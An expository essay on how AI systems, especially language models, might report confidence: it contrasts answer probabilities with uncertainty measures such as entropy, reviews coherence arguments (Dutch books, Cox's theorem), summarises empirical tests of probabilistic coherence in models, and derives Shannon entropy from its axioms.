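# Which measure of uncertainty an AI system should report as its confidence

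## What a confidence report says and what it is computed from

An AI system that answers questions can attach a number to each answer to express its confidence. A medical assistant might return a diagnosis with "80%" beside it, and a program that sorts documents might rank its labels from least to most doubtful. Researchers call this uncertainty quantification. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. These models generate false statements as fluently as true ones, and the number is meant to help readers tell them apart.

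An AI system may report its confidence as the probability that its answer is right, a score for how much its answers vary when someone repeats the question, or a percentage that it writes because the user asked for one. These quantities measure different things and can rank the same two answers in opposite orders, so choosing between them requires an argument about what the number should mean.

### Two questions under one word

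Suppose a user asks a language model for the capital of France and it answers "Paris". The everyday question "how sure is it?" could mean how likely "Paris" is to be right, or how widely the model's possible answers are spread across Paris, Toulouse, Lyon and others. The example comes from *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025).

Confidence is the probability a system assigns to one answer being correct. An uncertainty measure is a function that turns a probability distribution over answers into one number for how spread out it is. If the system picks "Lyon" instead of "Paris" from the same distribution, its confidence changes but the uncertainty doesn't, because the function doesn't take the chosen answer as an input.

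In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) write uncertainty as U(x), which depends only on the question x, and confidence as C(x, s), which also depends on a specific response s. In their example, a model's prediction of some quantity follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The variance σ² is an uncertainty measure, while −|y − μ|/σ can serve as a confidence score for a particular guess y. The variance is the same for every guess, but the score falls as y moves away from μ.

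*A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that some researchers distinguish uncertainty from confidence, but a large group does not. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) also finds the terms used loosely, and adds its own definition of uncertainty as the fluctuation of a model's confidence over many trials and tasks. A prompt in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) asks a model to rate its own answer and defines uncertainty as "the probability that your answer would be wrong", which is one minus confidence. A reported "uncertainty 0.3" therefore has no fixed meaning unless the reader knows which function produced it.

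### How a language model yields an answer distribution

A language model operates on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a raw score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The program generates text by drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use the example "Who directed Fight Club?" The first draw may give "David". The program appends "David" to the text and runs the model again, and the next draw may give "Fincher". The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it.

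Because a model samples its responses at random, it can respond differently when asked the same question again. The answer distribution is the set of probabilities with which the model gives each distinct answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Different strings can give the same answer, as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" do. To group such strings, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 responses to each question and reduced each response to a short standard form. They used a second language model to do this for trivia questions and mostly simple pattern matching for mathematics. The share of the 50 responses that reduce to "Paris" estimates the total probability of all strings that give that answer.

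The distribution also depends on settings that the operator picks. The main one is temperature, a number T that divides every logit before the conversion, so that token k with logit x_k gets the probability

p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T).

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a high temperature spreads it more evenly. At temperature 0 the model always picks its most likely token, so measures that rely on varied samples degenerate, as Lin and colleagues point out. Operators often exclude unlikely tokens as well. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set whose combined probability exceeds p. Keeling and Street suggest temperature 1 with no tokens excluded as the least arbitrary choice, because it reproduces the probabilities the model learned in training.

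### Three raw materials

A system can compute its confidence report from token probabilities, from repeated samples or from the model's own statement. With token probabilities, the system gives the model a prompt such as "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and reads off the probability of the token "True". With repeated samples, it asks the model 100 times who directed the film and counts the answers. If 95 of them are "David Fincher", the usual inference is a confidence of about 95% in that answer. If 40 are Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, the confidence in Fincher is about 40%. The system can also ask the model how confident it is and use the figure it writes, called its stated confidence.

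The three measures differ in the access and computation they require. Many companies offer their models only through an interface that returns text, so users can't get token probabilities. Sampling works with text alone but multiplies the computation by the number of samples. A stated percentage adds one line of output and is often the only measure available to ordinary users.

A model's stated confidence and its token-probability confidence generally do not agree, so they are not interchangeable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two in 30 publicly available models on eight classification tasks. When they averaged each signal over a whole task and compared across models and prompts, the correlation was 0.48. Question by question, it averaged 0.135, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 a perfect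 one. The question-level figure is the one that matters to someone deciding whether to accept a given answer. It shows that two systems could both display "confidence" based on nearly unrelated measures. It does not show which signal is at fault, and Zhang and colleagues do not treat the token probabilities as the truth about the model's uncertainty.

### Producing an answer and its being true

An answer's share of the answer distribution is the probability that the model emits those words, which is different from the probability that the answer is true. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, rewards a model for predicting the next token of existing text. According to *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024), the token probabilities of a pre-trained model do tend to match how often those tokens occur. Pre-training therefore rewards a model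 for giving high probability to a falsehood that people often write down.

Wording is one reason that what a confidence report says can differ from what it is computed from. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, observed that if a claim has many paraphrases, each can have a low probability even when the claim itself is not in doubt. Grouping answers by meaning fixes this for short answers. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes a further problem in longer text. A model writing a biography may split probability between giving the year of graduation and giving the field of study, which lowers the token probabilities but has no bearing on whether the year, once written, is correct.

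Questions with several right answers are harder, because the grouping does not help. For example, one question in the arithmetic test by Lin, Hilton and Evans is to name any prime number below 208. A model that picked evenly among the 46 correct answers would give each a probability of about 2% and be right every time. In their experiment with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, the token probabilities on such questions were far too low. Their mean squared error against the actual outcomes was 37.4% (lower is better), worse than the 34.1% from giving every question the same confidence. After some training on other arithmetic problems, the model's stated confidence had an error of 22.0%.

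A model's answers can also be narrowly distributed but wrong. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) varied how much of the relevant context a model received and found that the model gave the same wrong answer to some questions with high confidence. Sampling cannot expose this kind of error, because every sample repeats it. A wide distribution can also occur when the most common answer is reliable. When Nakkiran and colleagues had pre-trained models reason step by step through grade-school mathematics problems, the most frequent final answer was almost always correct, even though it was only a weak plurality of the samples.

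Frequency sometimes matches correctness, but this has to be tested. Across more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, Nakkiran and colleagues found that when models fresh from pre-training answered directly, their frequencies were close to their success rates in nearly every case. Many of the models with further training as assistants did not show this match, and most of those were overconfident. The public uses the assistants, so the favourable result covers the less common case. Treating such frequencies as expressing anything like a belief requires a separate assumption.

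### Questions A and B

If we set those problems aside, we can take two answer distributions at face value. On question A, a model produces five distinct answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. On question B, it produces two, each with probability 0.5. Should the system report more confidence on question A or question B?

Someone who must act on a single answer is better off with A, whose leading answer will be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for B. But B leaves only two candidates, so one check settles which is right, whereas A leaves five and may take as many as four checks. If the report is just the probability of the leading answer, A ranks higher. Reasonable measures differ in whether they also account for how the remaining probability is distributed, and some of them put B ahead.

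Both kinds of number are computed from the same list of probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) uses the highest probability as the model's confidence in its choice, and the entropy, a standard measure of spread, as its hesitation over the options. A higher top probability usually comes with lower entropy, but *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) notes that this isn't always so, because entropy also depends on the probabilities of the answers not chosen.

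Changing the temperature can reverse even the simple comparison, although the questions and the model's training stay the same. Suppose that every answer is a single token and that the figures above hold at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the leading answer to A rises to 0.9. At temperature 2, it falls to 0.38, below the 0.5 for B, which stays the same at any positive temperature.

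### What the number is for

A confidence report helps people decide whether to rely on an answer. A system can also use it to abstain when confidence is too low, which is called selective prediction, or to pass the question to a person or a stronger model. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin and colleagues estimated how much abstaining improved accuracy for LLaMA, a model from Meta, on a set of trivia questions. LLaMA was right about 62% of the time when it answered every question, and about 90% of the time on the half where its sampled answers agreed most.

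Confidence seems the natural input for deciding whether to accept or refuse one answer, since two responses to the same question can differ in quality and an uncertainty measure gives both the same score. In experiments by Lin, Trivedi and Sun, scores specific to a response typically predicted the correctness of individual responses better than scores for the question as a whole. But with LLaMA 2 on the trivia set, the best predictor was semantic entropy, which measures spread over meanings and ignores which response the model gave. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* provides stronger evidence for entropy, which accounted for 24.3% of the variance in accuracy in one condition, compared with 18.6% for confidence. So even if confidence is the better quantity in principle, the available estimates of it may not predict correctness better than uncertainty measures do.

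Confidence scores can be used to choose between different models' answers only if the scores are on the same scale. *Luq* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had several models write long answers to the same question and kept the one from the model whose samples varied least, which raised factual accuracy by up to 5%. Scores from different measures are generally not on the same scale, though probabilities at least all range from 0 to 1. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) found values of semantic entropy above 100 on a test where other measures of spread could not exceed 1.

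The choice of a measure depends partly on axioms, which are general requirements such as that the uncertainties of two unrelated outcomes should add up. Axioms can narrow the options before anyone considers how the measure will be used, though people who accept different axioms end up with different measures. The choice also depends on the decision at stake, because a wrong answer and a refusal seldom do equal harm, and a measure that suits a search among candidates may suit a single irrevocable choice badly. Calibration, the agreement between reported probabilities and observed frequencies, matters wherever somebody will read the number as a probability. It doesn't apply to an entropy of 1.4 bits, because there is no observed frequency to compare that number with.

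The last is dependence between outputs. Anything a model learned wrongly can appear in all fifty samples drawn from it, so the samples are not fifty independent pieces of evidence. Answers also often build on one another. If A and B were successive steps in one calculation, confidence in the result would depend on how a mistake in A affects B, and neither list of probabilities contains that information.

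## Probability as the scale of confidence

A system could rank its answers by rating them from one to ten, but probabilities for a finite set of claims must also satisfy three axioms. No claim has a probability below 0, a claim that is certain has probability 1, and if two claims can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. A set of confidences is coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. Two classical arguments, one starting from bets and the other from consistency in reasoning, conclude that rational degrees of confidence must be coherent.

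### The Dutch book argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one party a loss whatever the outcome. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey linked such bets to incoherent belief in 1926, and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti gave the theorem its classic form in 1937. The argument has four premises.

1. An agent with confidence q in a claim regards q as the fair price of a contract that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. It will buy the contract for q or less and sell it for q or more.
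2. An agent that regards each of several bets as fair will accept them all together.
3. If the agent's confidences break the axioms, somebody can choose bets at those prices that guarantee the agent a loss. If the confidences obey the axioms, nobody can.
4. Confidences that commit an agent to a guaranteed loss are irrational.

Premise 3 is de Finetti's theorem. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) illustrates it with two claims, exactly one of which is true. An agent has confidence 0.6 in the first and 0.5 in the second. A bookmaker sells the agent a contract on each claim, priced at the agent's confidence, that pays 1 if the claim is true. The agent pays 1.10 for the two contracts and gets back exactly 1. If the confidences were 0.5 and 0.4 instead, the bookmaker would buy both contracts from the agent for 0.90 and collect 1.

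The loss is harder to spot when it depends on three claims. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked language models how likely a stock's daily return was to fall in various ranges, measured in standard deviations. One model gave 0.4000 for the range from −1 to 0, 0.3833 for the range from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 for the whole range from −1 to 1. At these prices, a trader who buys bets on both halves for a total of 0.7833 and sells a bet on the whole range for 0.8167 keeps about 0.033, because the later payments cancel out whatever the stock does.

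Critics mostly attack the first premise, because betting behaviour is not the same as belief. People refuse bets they think favourable, and they buy lottery tickets they know to be overpriced. A language model has no money to lose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned the guaranteed loss only in passing, and philosophers still dispute what he meant it to show.

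One reply, from the philosopher David Christensen's *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, does not rely on monetary loss. It starts with a person who believes P but disbelieves "P or Q". That person falls short of ideal rationality even if the beliefs never lead to any loss, and someone who is more confident of P than of "P or Q" seems to fall short in much the same way. On this view, the bets only reveal a fault that the beliefs already have.

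Another reply is that many AI systems do act on their numbers. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) describes a system that reports 0.7 when asked whether a claim has support and 0.6 when asked whether it lacks support. A program that accepts anything above 0.5 would accept both, so its action depends on how the question is phrased. I find no gap in this reply where a program applies a threshold, but it doesn't apply to a percentage that a system only displays.

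### Cox's theorem

The American physicist Richard Cox published an argument in 1946 that involves no bets. It assumes the following about the plausibility of claims.

1. The plausibility of a claim, given some information, is a single real number.
2. The plausibility of "not X" depends only on the plausibility of X. The plausibility of "X and Y" depends only on the plausibility of X and the plausibility of Y once X is granted.
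3. If there are two ways to work out a plausibility, they give the same result.
4. The functions in the second assumption are regular: they are continuous, and the one for "and" always increases when either of its inputs does.

Write F for the function that combines two plausibilities into the plausibility of "X and Y". With three claims one can combine the first two and then add the third, or combine the last two and then add the first. The third assumption requires

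F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

This already excludes some natural rules, such as averaging. Suppose F takes the average, and the three plausibilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Combining the first two gives 0.9, and combining that with the third gives 0.6. But if we start with the last two, we get 0.6, and combining that with the first gives 0.75.

Given the regularity assumption, every F that passes can be turned into multiplication by a rescaling w that preserves the order of plausibilities, so that w(F(x, y)) = w(x)·w(y). A similar argument about negation shows that w(X)^r + w(not X)^r = 1 for some positive r. Then p = w^r obeys the rules of probability. A scale that satisfies Cox's assumptions, as a one-to-ten rating could, therefore need not be a probability scale itself, but some order-preserving conversion turns it into one.

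The usual objection to Cox's argument is that it depends heavily on regularity assumptions that rationality alone doesn't require. Suppose F takes the smaller of its two inputs, so that a chain of claims is as plausible as its least plausible step. This rule passes the three-claim test and is ruled out only by the requirement that F increase with both inputs. If the first claim has plausibility 0.6, raising the second from 0.7 to 0.9 leaves the result at 0.6. A defender of Cox can answer that better evidence for one step should make the whole chain more plausible, which seems right to me for most questions a system will meet.

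Continuity is harder to defend on such grounds. In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern constructed a finite set of claims whose plausibilities come from smooth, increasing functions but can't be rescaled into probabilities. With so few claims, the three-claim equation constrains F at only a few points. The standard reply is to enlarge the set, for instance by adding claims about any number of coin tosses, until the plausibilities fill the scale closely enough for the proof to work. This adds an assumption, though a mild one for a system that must answer questions about anything.

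Both arguments assume that one number per claim is enough. An agent that buys a contract only at prices below 0.4 and sells it only at prices above 0.6 rejects the first premise of each. Arguments from accuracy, in which reports are penalised by their distance from the truth, also lead to the same axioms.

### What the axioms require of a set of reports

If a question has exactly one right answer, a system's confidences in all the candidate answers must sum to 1, because one of them must be right and no two can be. If the list leaves out some candidates, the sum may be lower but never higher. These rules don't apply to questions with several right answers, like the earlier one about primes.

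Other questions take two steps, such as "What is the birthplace of the director of *Fight Club*?" The probability of Y given X is defined as P(X and Y)/P(X), which rearranges to the product rule, P(X and Y) = P(X)·P(Y given X). If the confidence in Fincher is 0.9, and the confidence in Denver given Fincher is 0.8, the confidence that both steps are right must be 0.72. The confidence in "Denver" alone can be higher, because some other director might also come from Denver. The law of total probability adds that case:

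P(Denver) = P(Fincher)·P(Denver given Fincher) + P(not Fincher)·P(Denver given not Fincher).

A system must not be more confident in a claim than in anything that claim entails. If X entails Y, then Y is true whenever X is true and may also be true when X is false, so P(Y) = P(X) + P(Y and not X). The last term can't be negative, so P(Y) is at least P(X). For example, a system must not be more confident that the director comes from Denver than that the director comes from Colorado.

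All of these requirements concern whether reports are consistent with each other, and a system can meet them while being wrong about everything. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. The axioms also don't rank questions A and B from earlier. The lists 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, 0.5 both sum to 1, and the axioms don't specify how to summarise either in one number.

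### Testing three kinds of confidence

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, turned these requirements into tests. They argue that calibration alone is not enough, because giving every answer the same score, equal to the model's overall accuracy, is perfectly calibrated. The paper appeared in a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, and workshop papers usually receive lighter review than those in the main programme.

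Their main model was Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba. They drew 16 samples per question at temperature 0.5 and computed stated, logit-based and sampling-based confidence. Logit-based confidence is the probability of "True" relative to "False" when the model judges a proposed answer. Sampling-based confidence is the share of the 16 samples that give an answer with the same meaning. They excluded refusals and cut-off responses.

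The test of whether confidence in rival answers sums to 1 used 1,500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with unambiguous answers. On average, the total missed 1 by 5.055 for stated confidence and by 4.132 for logit-based confidence. Errors that large are possible because both scores were near certainty for almost every answer. If a model gives six different answers over 16 attempts and states 100% confidence in each, the total is 6. Sampling-based confidence can't fail this test, because the shares of one set of samples always sum to 1.

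Matta and colleagues tested the other two requirements on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions that comes with the sub-questions and their correct answers. They compared the model's confidence on the full question with its confidence in the correct first answer multiplied by its confidence on the second step when the prompt supplies that first answer. They also counted an entailment violation whenever the model was more confident on the full question than on the second step with the first answer supplied, since that second step should be easier.

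Saturation makes the product rule easier to satisfy, because 1 equals 1 times 1. Stated confidence deviated from the rule by 0.060 on average and had an entailment violation rate of 4.9%. A system that wrote "100%" beside everything would pass both tests perfectly. Sampling-based scores, which used the whole range from 0 to 1, deviated from the product rule by 0.257, about as much as logit-based scores (0.268), and violated entailment on 31% of questions.

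Yet of the three measures, the sampling-based scores were best at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Their AUROC, which measures this ability on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.825, compared with 0.559 for stated confidence and 0.596 for logit-based confidence. Anyone who chose a measure by its entailment violations alone would have picked one that barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

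Another test used ParaRel, a set of factual prompts in several wordings. Rewording a prompt changed sampling-based confidence by 0.163 on average and the saturated scores by only 0.025. The size of this test is unclear, because the main text describes 1,500 facts with two wordings each but the appendix describes 214 prompts on 35 facts.

Matta and colleagues repeated the tests on nine other models, with 200 questions per task. Only five of them have results on the two-step questions. Their entailment violation rates range from 14% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 40% for an 8-billion-parameter one, but the standard errors imply that each rate is based on only about 14 to 40 usable questions. Asking the larger of these two models to think step by step reduced its deviation from the product rule from 0.244 to 0.144. This seems to conflict with the abstract's claim that interventions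 that lower calibration error leave such violations unchanged.

### What a violation shows

The 31% figure comes from the frequencies of sampled answers, while the axioms apply to credences, the degrees of belief that an ideally coherent system would hold. Matta and colleagues connect the two by explicitly assuming that a model's answer distribution at the test temperature equals its credences, which they call sampling faithfulness. Under this assumption, if 60% of the samples are "Denver", the credence in Denver is 0.6. They note that research on sampling usually relies on this assumption without stating it.

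There are good reasons to doubt this assumption. Changing the temperature changes the frequencies, so unless the credences change too, the assumption can't hold at every temperature, and the paper gives no argument for choosing a temperature of 0.5. The paper's own definitions also create a difficulty, because a rational agent that gains only from right answers always gives the answer it considers most probable. Its answer distribution would put probability 1 on that answer even if its credence were 0.6, so the more closely a model follows this policy, the less its frequencies reveal about its credences.

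A violation therefore shows that the credences are incoherent, that the frequencies don't match them, or both. Matta and colleagues accept this and argue that either failure disqualifies the number for uses that need a coherent probability, such as a threshold for abstaining, which seems right. But they also call the violations "model-level failures", which is a claim about the model's beliefs. By their own rule, they can attribute violations to those beliefs only when the measure is stable under rewording, and sampling-based confidence wasn't.

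Even if sampling faithfulness held, the entailment test would still have a weakness, because it supplies the correct first answer, which may not be the one the model would have given. For example, a model might assign a probability near 1 to the false claim that Sofia Coppola directed *Fight Club*, and a high probability to her actual birthplace, New York. Asked where the film's director was born, it answers "New York" with confidence 0.9. Told that the director is Fincher, it answers "Denver" with confidence 0.6. The test counts this as a violation, but these are confidences in different answers given different information, and one probability distribution can contain both. The product-rule test has the same problem, because it multiplies by the model's tiny confidence in Fincher. Matta and colleagues don't separate such cases from real incoherence.

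Chance also adds violations. If the leading answer had a true share of 0.6 on both questions, two sets of 16 samples would come out in the forbidden order roughly 40% of the time. Matta and colleagues compared 4, 8 and 16 samples and found that the effect of rewording grew with more samples. They concluded that the violations are not sampling noise, but this comparison covers only the rewording test. I would treat 31% as the rate at which one measure failed one test, not as the share of questions on which the model's beliefs are incoherent.

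### Other tests of coherence

Incoherence also appears in tests that don't depend on sampling faithfulness. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Zhu and Griffiths, who asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of logically related events. Combinations of these probabilities that should have equalled zero systematically differed from zero, much as they do in human judgments.

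Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, asked seven models for the probabilities of uncertain claims, their negations, and more specific and more general versions. When they asked GPT-4o directly, its probabilities for a claim and its negation summed to less than 90% or more than 110% in 59% of pairs. It gave the more specific claim a lower probability only 66% of the time. The 66% figure somewhat overstates the incoherence because they counted ties as failures, although ties are consistent with the probability axioms.

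The method used to extract a probability from a model can affect even the direction of the error. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should sum to 1. When they were read from the model's first token, their sum was too low by 0.264 on average, and the model answered "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 pairs. When the model wrote its probabilities out, the sum was too high by 0.054. These results therefore leave it unclear whether the model itself gives too little or too much probability to the two claims together, and Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from the readout.

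Andrews and Sarkar calculated the largest profit per unit staked that a trader could guarantee against each of 15 models. It ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, and irrelevant details in the prompt could raise it tenfold. Researchers differ on which of a model's probabilities must be consistent with each other. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes testing coherence within one assigned role, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that a model's probabilities should agree across roles. Filbry and colleagues distinguish coherence within a single chat from the stronger requirement that separate chats agree. Matta and colleagues argue for the stronger requirement, because the rules of probability still apply when a person is asked about rain in one conversation and about rain and cold in another. I think they are right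 for a service that answers each user in a fresh session, because two users who ask related questions should not get incompatible numbers.

The newest models come much closer to meeting that requirement. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven of them on the law of total probability, asking each question in a separate call. A typical item gives the track records of several news sources and asks how likely a claim is, how likely it is that one source is careful, and how likely the claim is if that source is careful and if it is not. The first answer should equal the probability computed from the others. The two differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Language models therefore need not be as incoherent as Freedman and Toni found them to be.

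Potash also used three wordings for some questions, to separate unstable answers from lasting inconsistency. In GLM 5.3, the disagreement mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce it. In Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5, a substantial part of the disagreement persisted across wordings. This part varied from item to item, so a fixed correction would not remove it.

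Within every model, larger disagreements went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly arithmetic, because when two routes to one probability disagree, at least one must be wrong. Still, a system can compute the disagreement without knowing the right answer and treat it as a warning sign. It can't tell from the disagreement alone which number to report. Where the disagreement was large, the direct answer was usually worse for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the answer computed from the parts was usually worse for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

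## Shannon entropy and the axioms that single it out

Shannon entropy is the most widely used way to summarise a list of probabilities in one number. Claude Shannon defined it in 1948 in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory, to measure how much information a source of messages, such as English text, produces. Shannon and later mathematicians proved that entropy is the only function that meets certain short lists of requirements. If a confidence report had to meet one of those lists, it would have to use entropy.

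### The entropy of A and B

The entropy of a distribution with probabilities p_1, ..., p_n is

H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i.

The quantity −log₂ p is often called the surprise of an outcome with probability p. It is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 2 bits for 1/4, and each further halving adds a bit. Entropy is the average surprise, and an answer with probability 0 contributes nothing to it. Entropy is 0 when one answer has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when all n possible answers are equally likely.

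Both answers to question B have probability 0.5, so its entropy is 1 bit. For question A, the leading answer has a surprise of 0.74 bits and the four others have 3.32 bits each. Its entropy is the average surprise, 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 3.32, or about 1.77 bits. The four unlikely answers together have 40% of the probability but contribute three quarters of the entropy.

So A has higher entropy, even though its leading answer is more likely to be right. A system that abstains when entropy exceeds 1.5 bits would answer B, where it is right half the time, and abstain on A, where it would be right 60% of the time.

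### Shannon's three requirements

Shannon asked what a measure H of uncertainty should satisfy and proposed three conditions.

1. Continuity: small changes in the probabilities change H only slightly.
2. Growth: if all outcomes are equally likely, H increases with their number.
3. Staging: if somebody splits a choice into two successive choices, H for the whole is H for the first choice plus H for the second, weighted by the probability that the second choice occurs.

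Shannon's example of splitting a choice into stages has three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The first stage is an even choice between the 1/2 outcome and the other two together, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Half the time, a second choice follows between the remaining two outcomes, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 and an entropy of 0.92 bits. The total is 1 + 0.5 × 0.92 = 1.46 bits. Applying the entropy formula directly to the three outcomes gives the same number.

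Shannon proved that every function with these three properties has the form −K Σ p_i log p_i, where the positive constant K only sets the unit. The proof begins with f(n), the uncertainty of n equally likely outcomes. A choice among eight outcomes can be made as three successive choices between two, so f(8) = 3f(2), and in general f(s^m) = m·f(s). Ten is not a power of two, but 10^10 lies between 2^33 and 2^34. Because f increases with n, 10·f(10) lies between 33·f(2) and 34·f(2), so f(10) is between 3.3 and 3.4 times f(2). Higher powers of ten narrow this interval around log₂ 10 = 3.32..., so f(10) = log₂ 10 · f(2). The same argument works for every n, so f(n) = K log n.

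Unequal probabilities come next. For question A, imagine ten equally likely tickets, six marked with the leading answer and one with each of the others. Drawing a ticket is worth log₂ 10 bits. One could also choose the answer first and then one of its tickets, and this second choice is worth log₂ 6 bits for the leading answer and nothing for the rest. Staging requires

log₂ 10 = H(A) + 0.6 log₂ 6,

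so H(A) = 3.32 − 1.55 = 1.77 bits. Tickets can represent any probabilities that are fractions, and continuity extends the result to all others.

The logarithm comes from a weak part of the staging condition, the requirement that the uncertainties of independent choices add up. *All you need is log* (Balsubramani, 2026) shows that additivity over independent repetitions, together with a mild monotonicity condition, also forces a logarithm in measures of how much several distributions differ. Only the second half of Shannon's proof determines the entropy of an uneven distribution like A, and it needs the whole staging condition, including the weights.

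### The chain rule

The staging condition extends directly to two outcomes X and Y that may depend on each other. Choosing the pair is the same as choosing X and then choosing Y from its probabilities given X. Each value x leads to its own second choice, which occurs with probability P(x), so

H(X, Y) = H(X) + Σ_x P(x)·H(Y given X = x).

This is the chain rule. The sum on the right is the conditional entropy H(Y given X), the expected uncertainty about Y once X is known.

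Suppose a system answering the earlier question about the birthplace of the director of *Fight Club* gives probability 0.9 to Fincher and 0.1 to Coppola. If the director is Fincher, it gives 0.8 to Denver and 0.2 to New York. If the director is Coppola, it gives 0.5 each to New York and Los Angeles. The entropy of the director is 0.47 bits. The entropy of the birthplace is 0.72 bits given Fincher and 1 bit given Coppola, which averages 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.75 bits. The director and birthplace together therefore have an entropy of 0.47 + 0.75 = 1.22 bits. Applying the formula directly to the four possible pairs, which have probabilities 0.72, 0.18, 0.05 and 0.05, also gives 1.22 bits.

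The conditional entropy is an average over the directors the system might have named. Once it has named Fincher, 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, assuming Fincher is correct.

Someone who ignores the director and looks only at the birthplace finds probabilities of 0.72, 0.23 and 0.05, with an entropy of 1.04 bits. Learning the director lowers this to 0.75 on average. Shannon showed that such knowledge never raises the average uncertainty, which gives subadditivity:

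H(X, Y) ≤ H(X) + H(Y),

with equality only if X and Y are independent. Here the pair has 1.22 bits, while the separate entropies sum to 1.51.

### Khinchin, Faddeev and a route through subadditivity

In the 1950s, the Soviet mathematicians Aleksandr Khinchin and Dmitry Faddeev each gave a different set of axioms for entropy. *Beyond the Shannon-Khinchin Formulation* (2014) lists Khinchin's in modern form: continuity, a maximum when all outcomes are equally likely, the chain rule, and expansibility (adding an impossible outcome doesn't change the entropy). The maximum and expansibility axioms replace Shannon's growth condition. By expansibility, five equally likely answers plus an impossible sixth have the same entropy as the five alone, and by the maximum axiom, this can't exceed the entropy of six equally likely answers.

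Faddeev needed no such condition. Alfréd Rényi's *On Measures of Entropy and Information* lists Faddeev's axioms: the order of the probabilities doesn't matter (symmetry), H is continuous for two outcomes, a fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and splitting an outcome of probability p into two parts with shares t and 1 − t adds p·H(t, 1 − t) to the entropy. According to *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss* (2011), the splitting axiom is equivalent to the general chain rule plus the condition that an outcome that is certain to happen has zero entropy.

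Later work weakened the other assumptions further. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) proves that the general chain rule and continuity suffice without symmetry. Some regularity condition is still needed, because standard mathematics allows pathological functions that obey the chain rule but are not multiples of entropy. The chain rule appears in all these versions. Rényi pointed out that plain additivity, which covers only independent outcomes, is much weaker. If it replaces the splitting axiom, many other functions qualify, including the Rényi entropies.

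One theorem avoids the chain rule. Aczél, Forte and Ng assumed symmetry, expansibility, additivity and subadditivity, and Csiszár (2008), in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures*, calls their result the most intuitively appealing of its kind. The only functions left are

c·H + C·H₀,

where c and C are not negative and H₀ is Hartley entropy, the logarithm of the number of answers with a probability above zero. Adding continuity for two outcomes removes the Hartley term. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) derives continuity at every probability strictly between 0 and 1 from subadditivity, so the extra assumption matters only at the point where an answer becomes impossible.

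Even without continuity, this theorem implies that A is more uncertain than B. Hartley entropy is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits for A and 1 bit for B, so both terms are higher for A, and so is every permitted combination of them. Treating B as more uncertain requires giving up at least one of the four assumptions.

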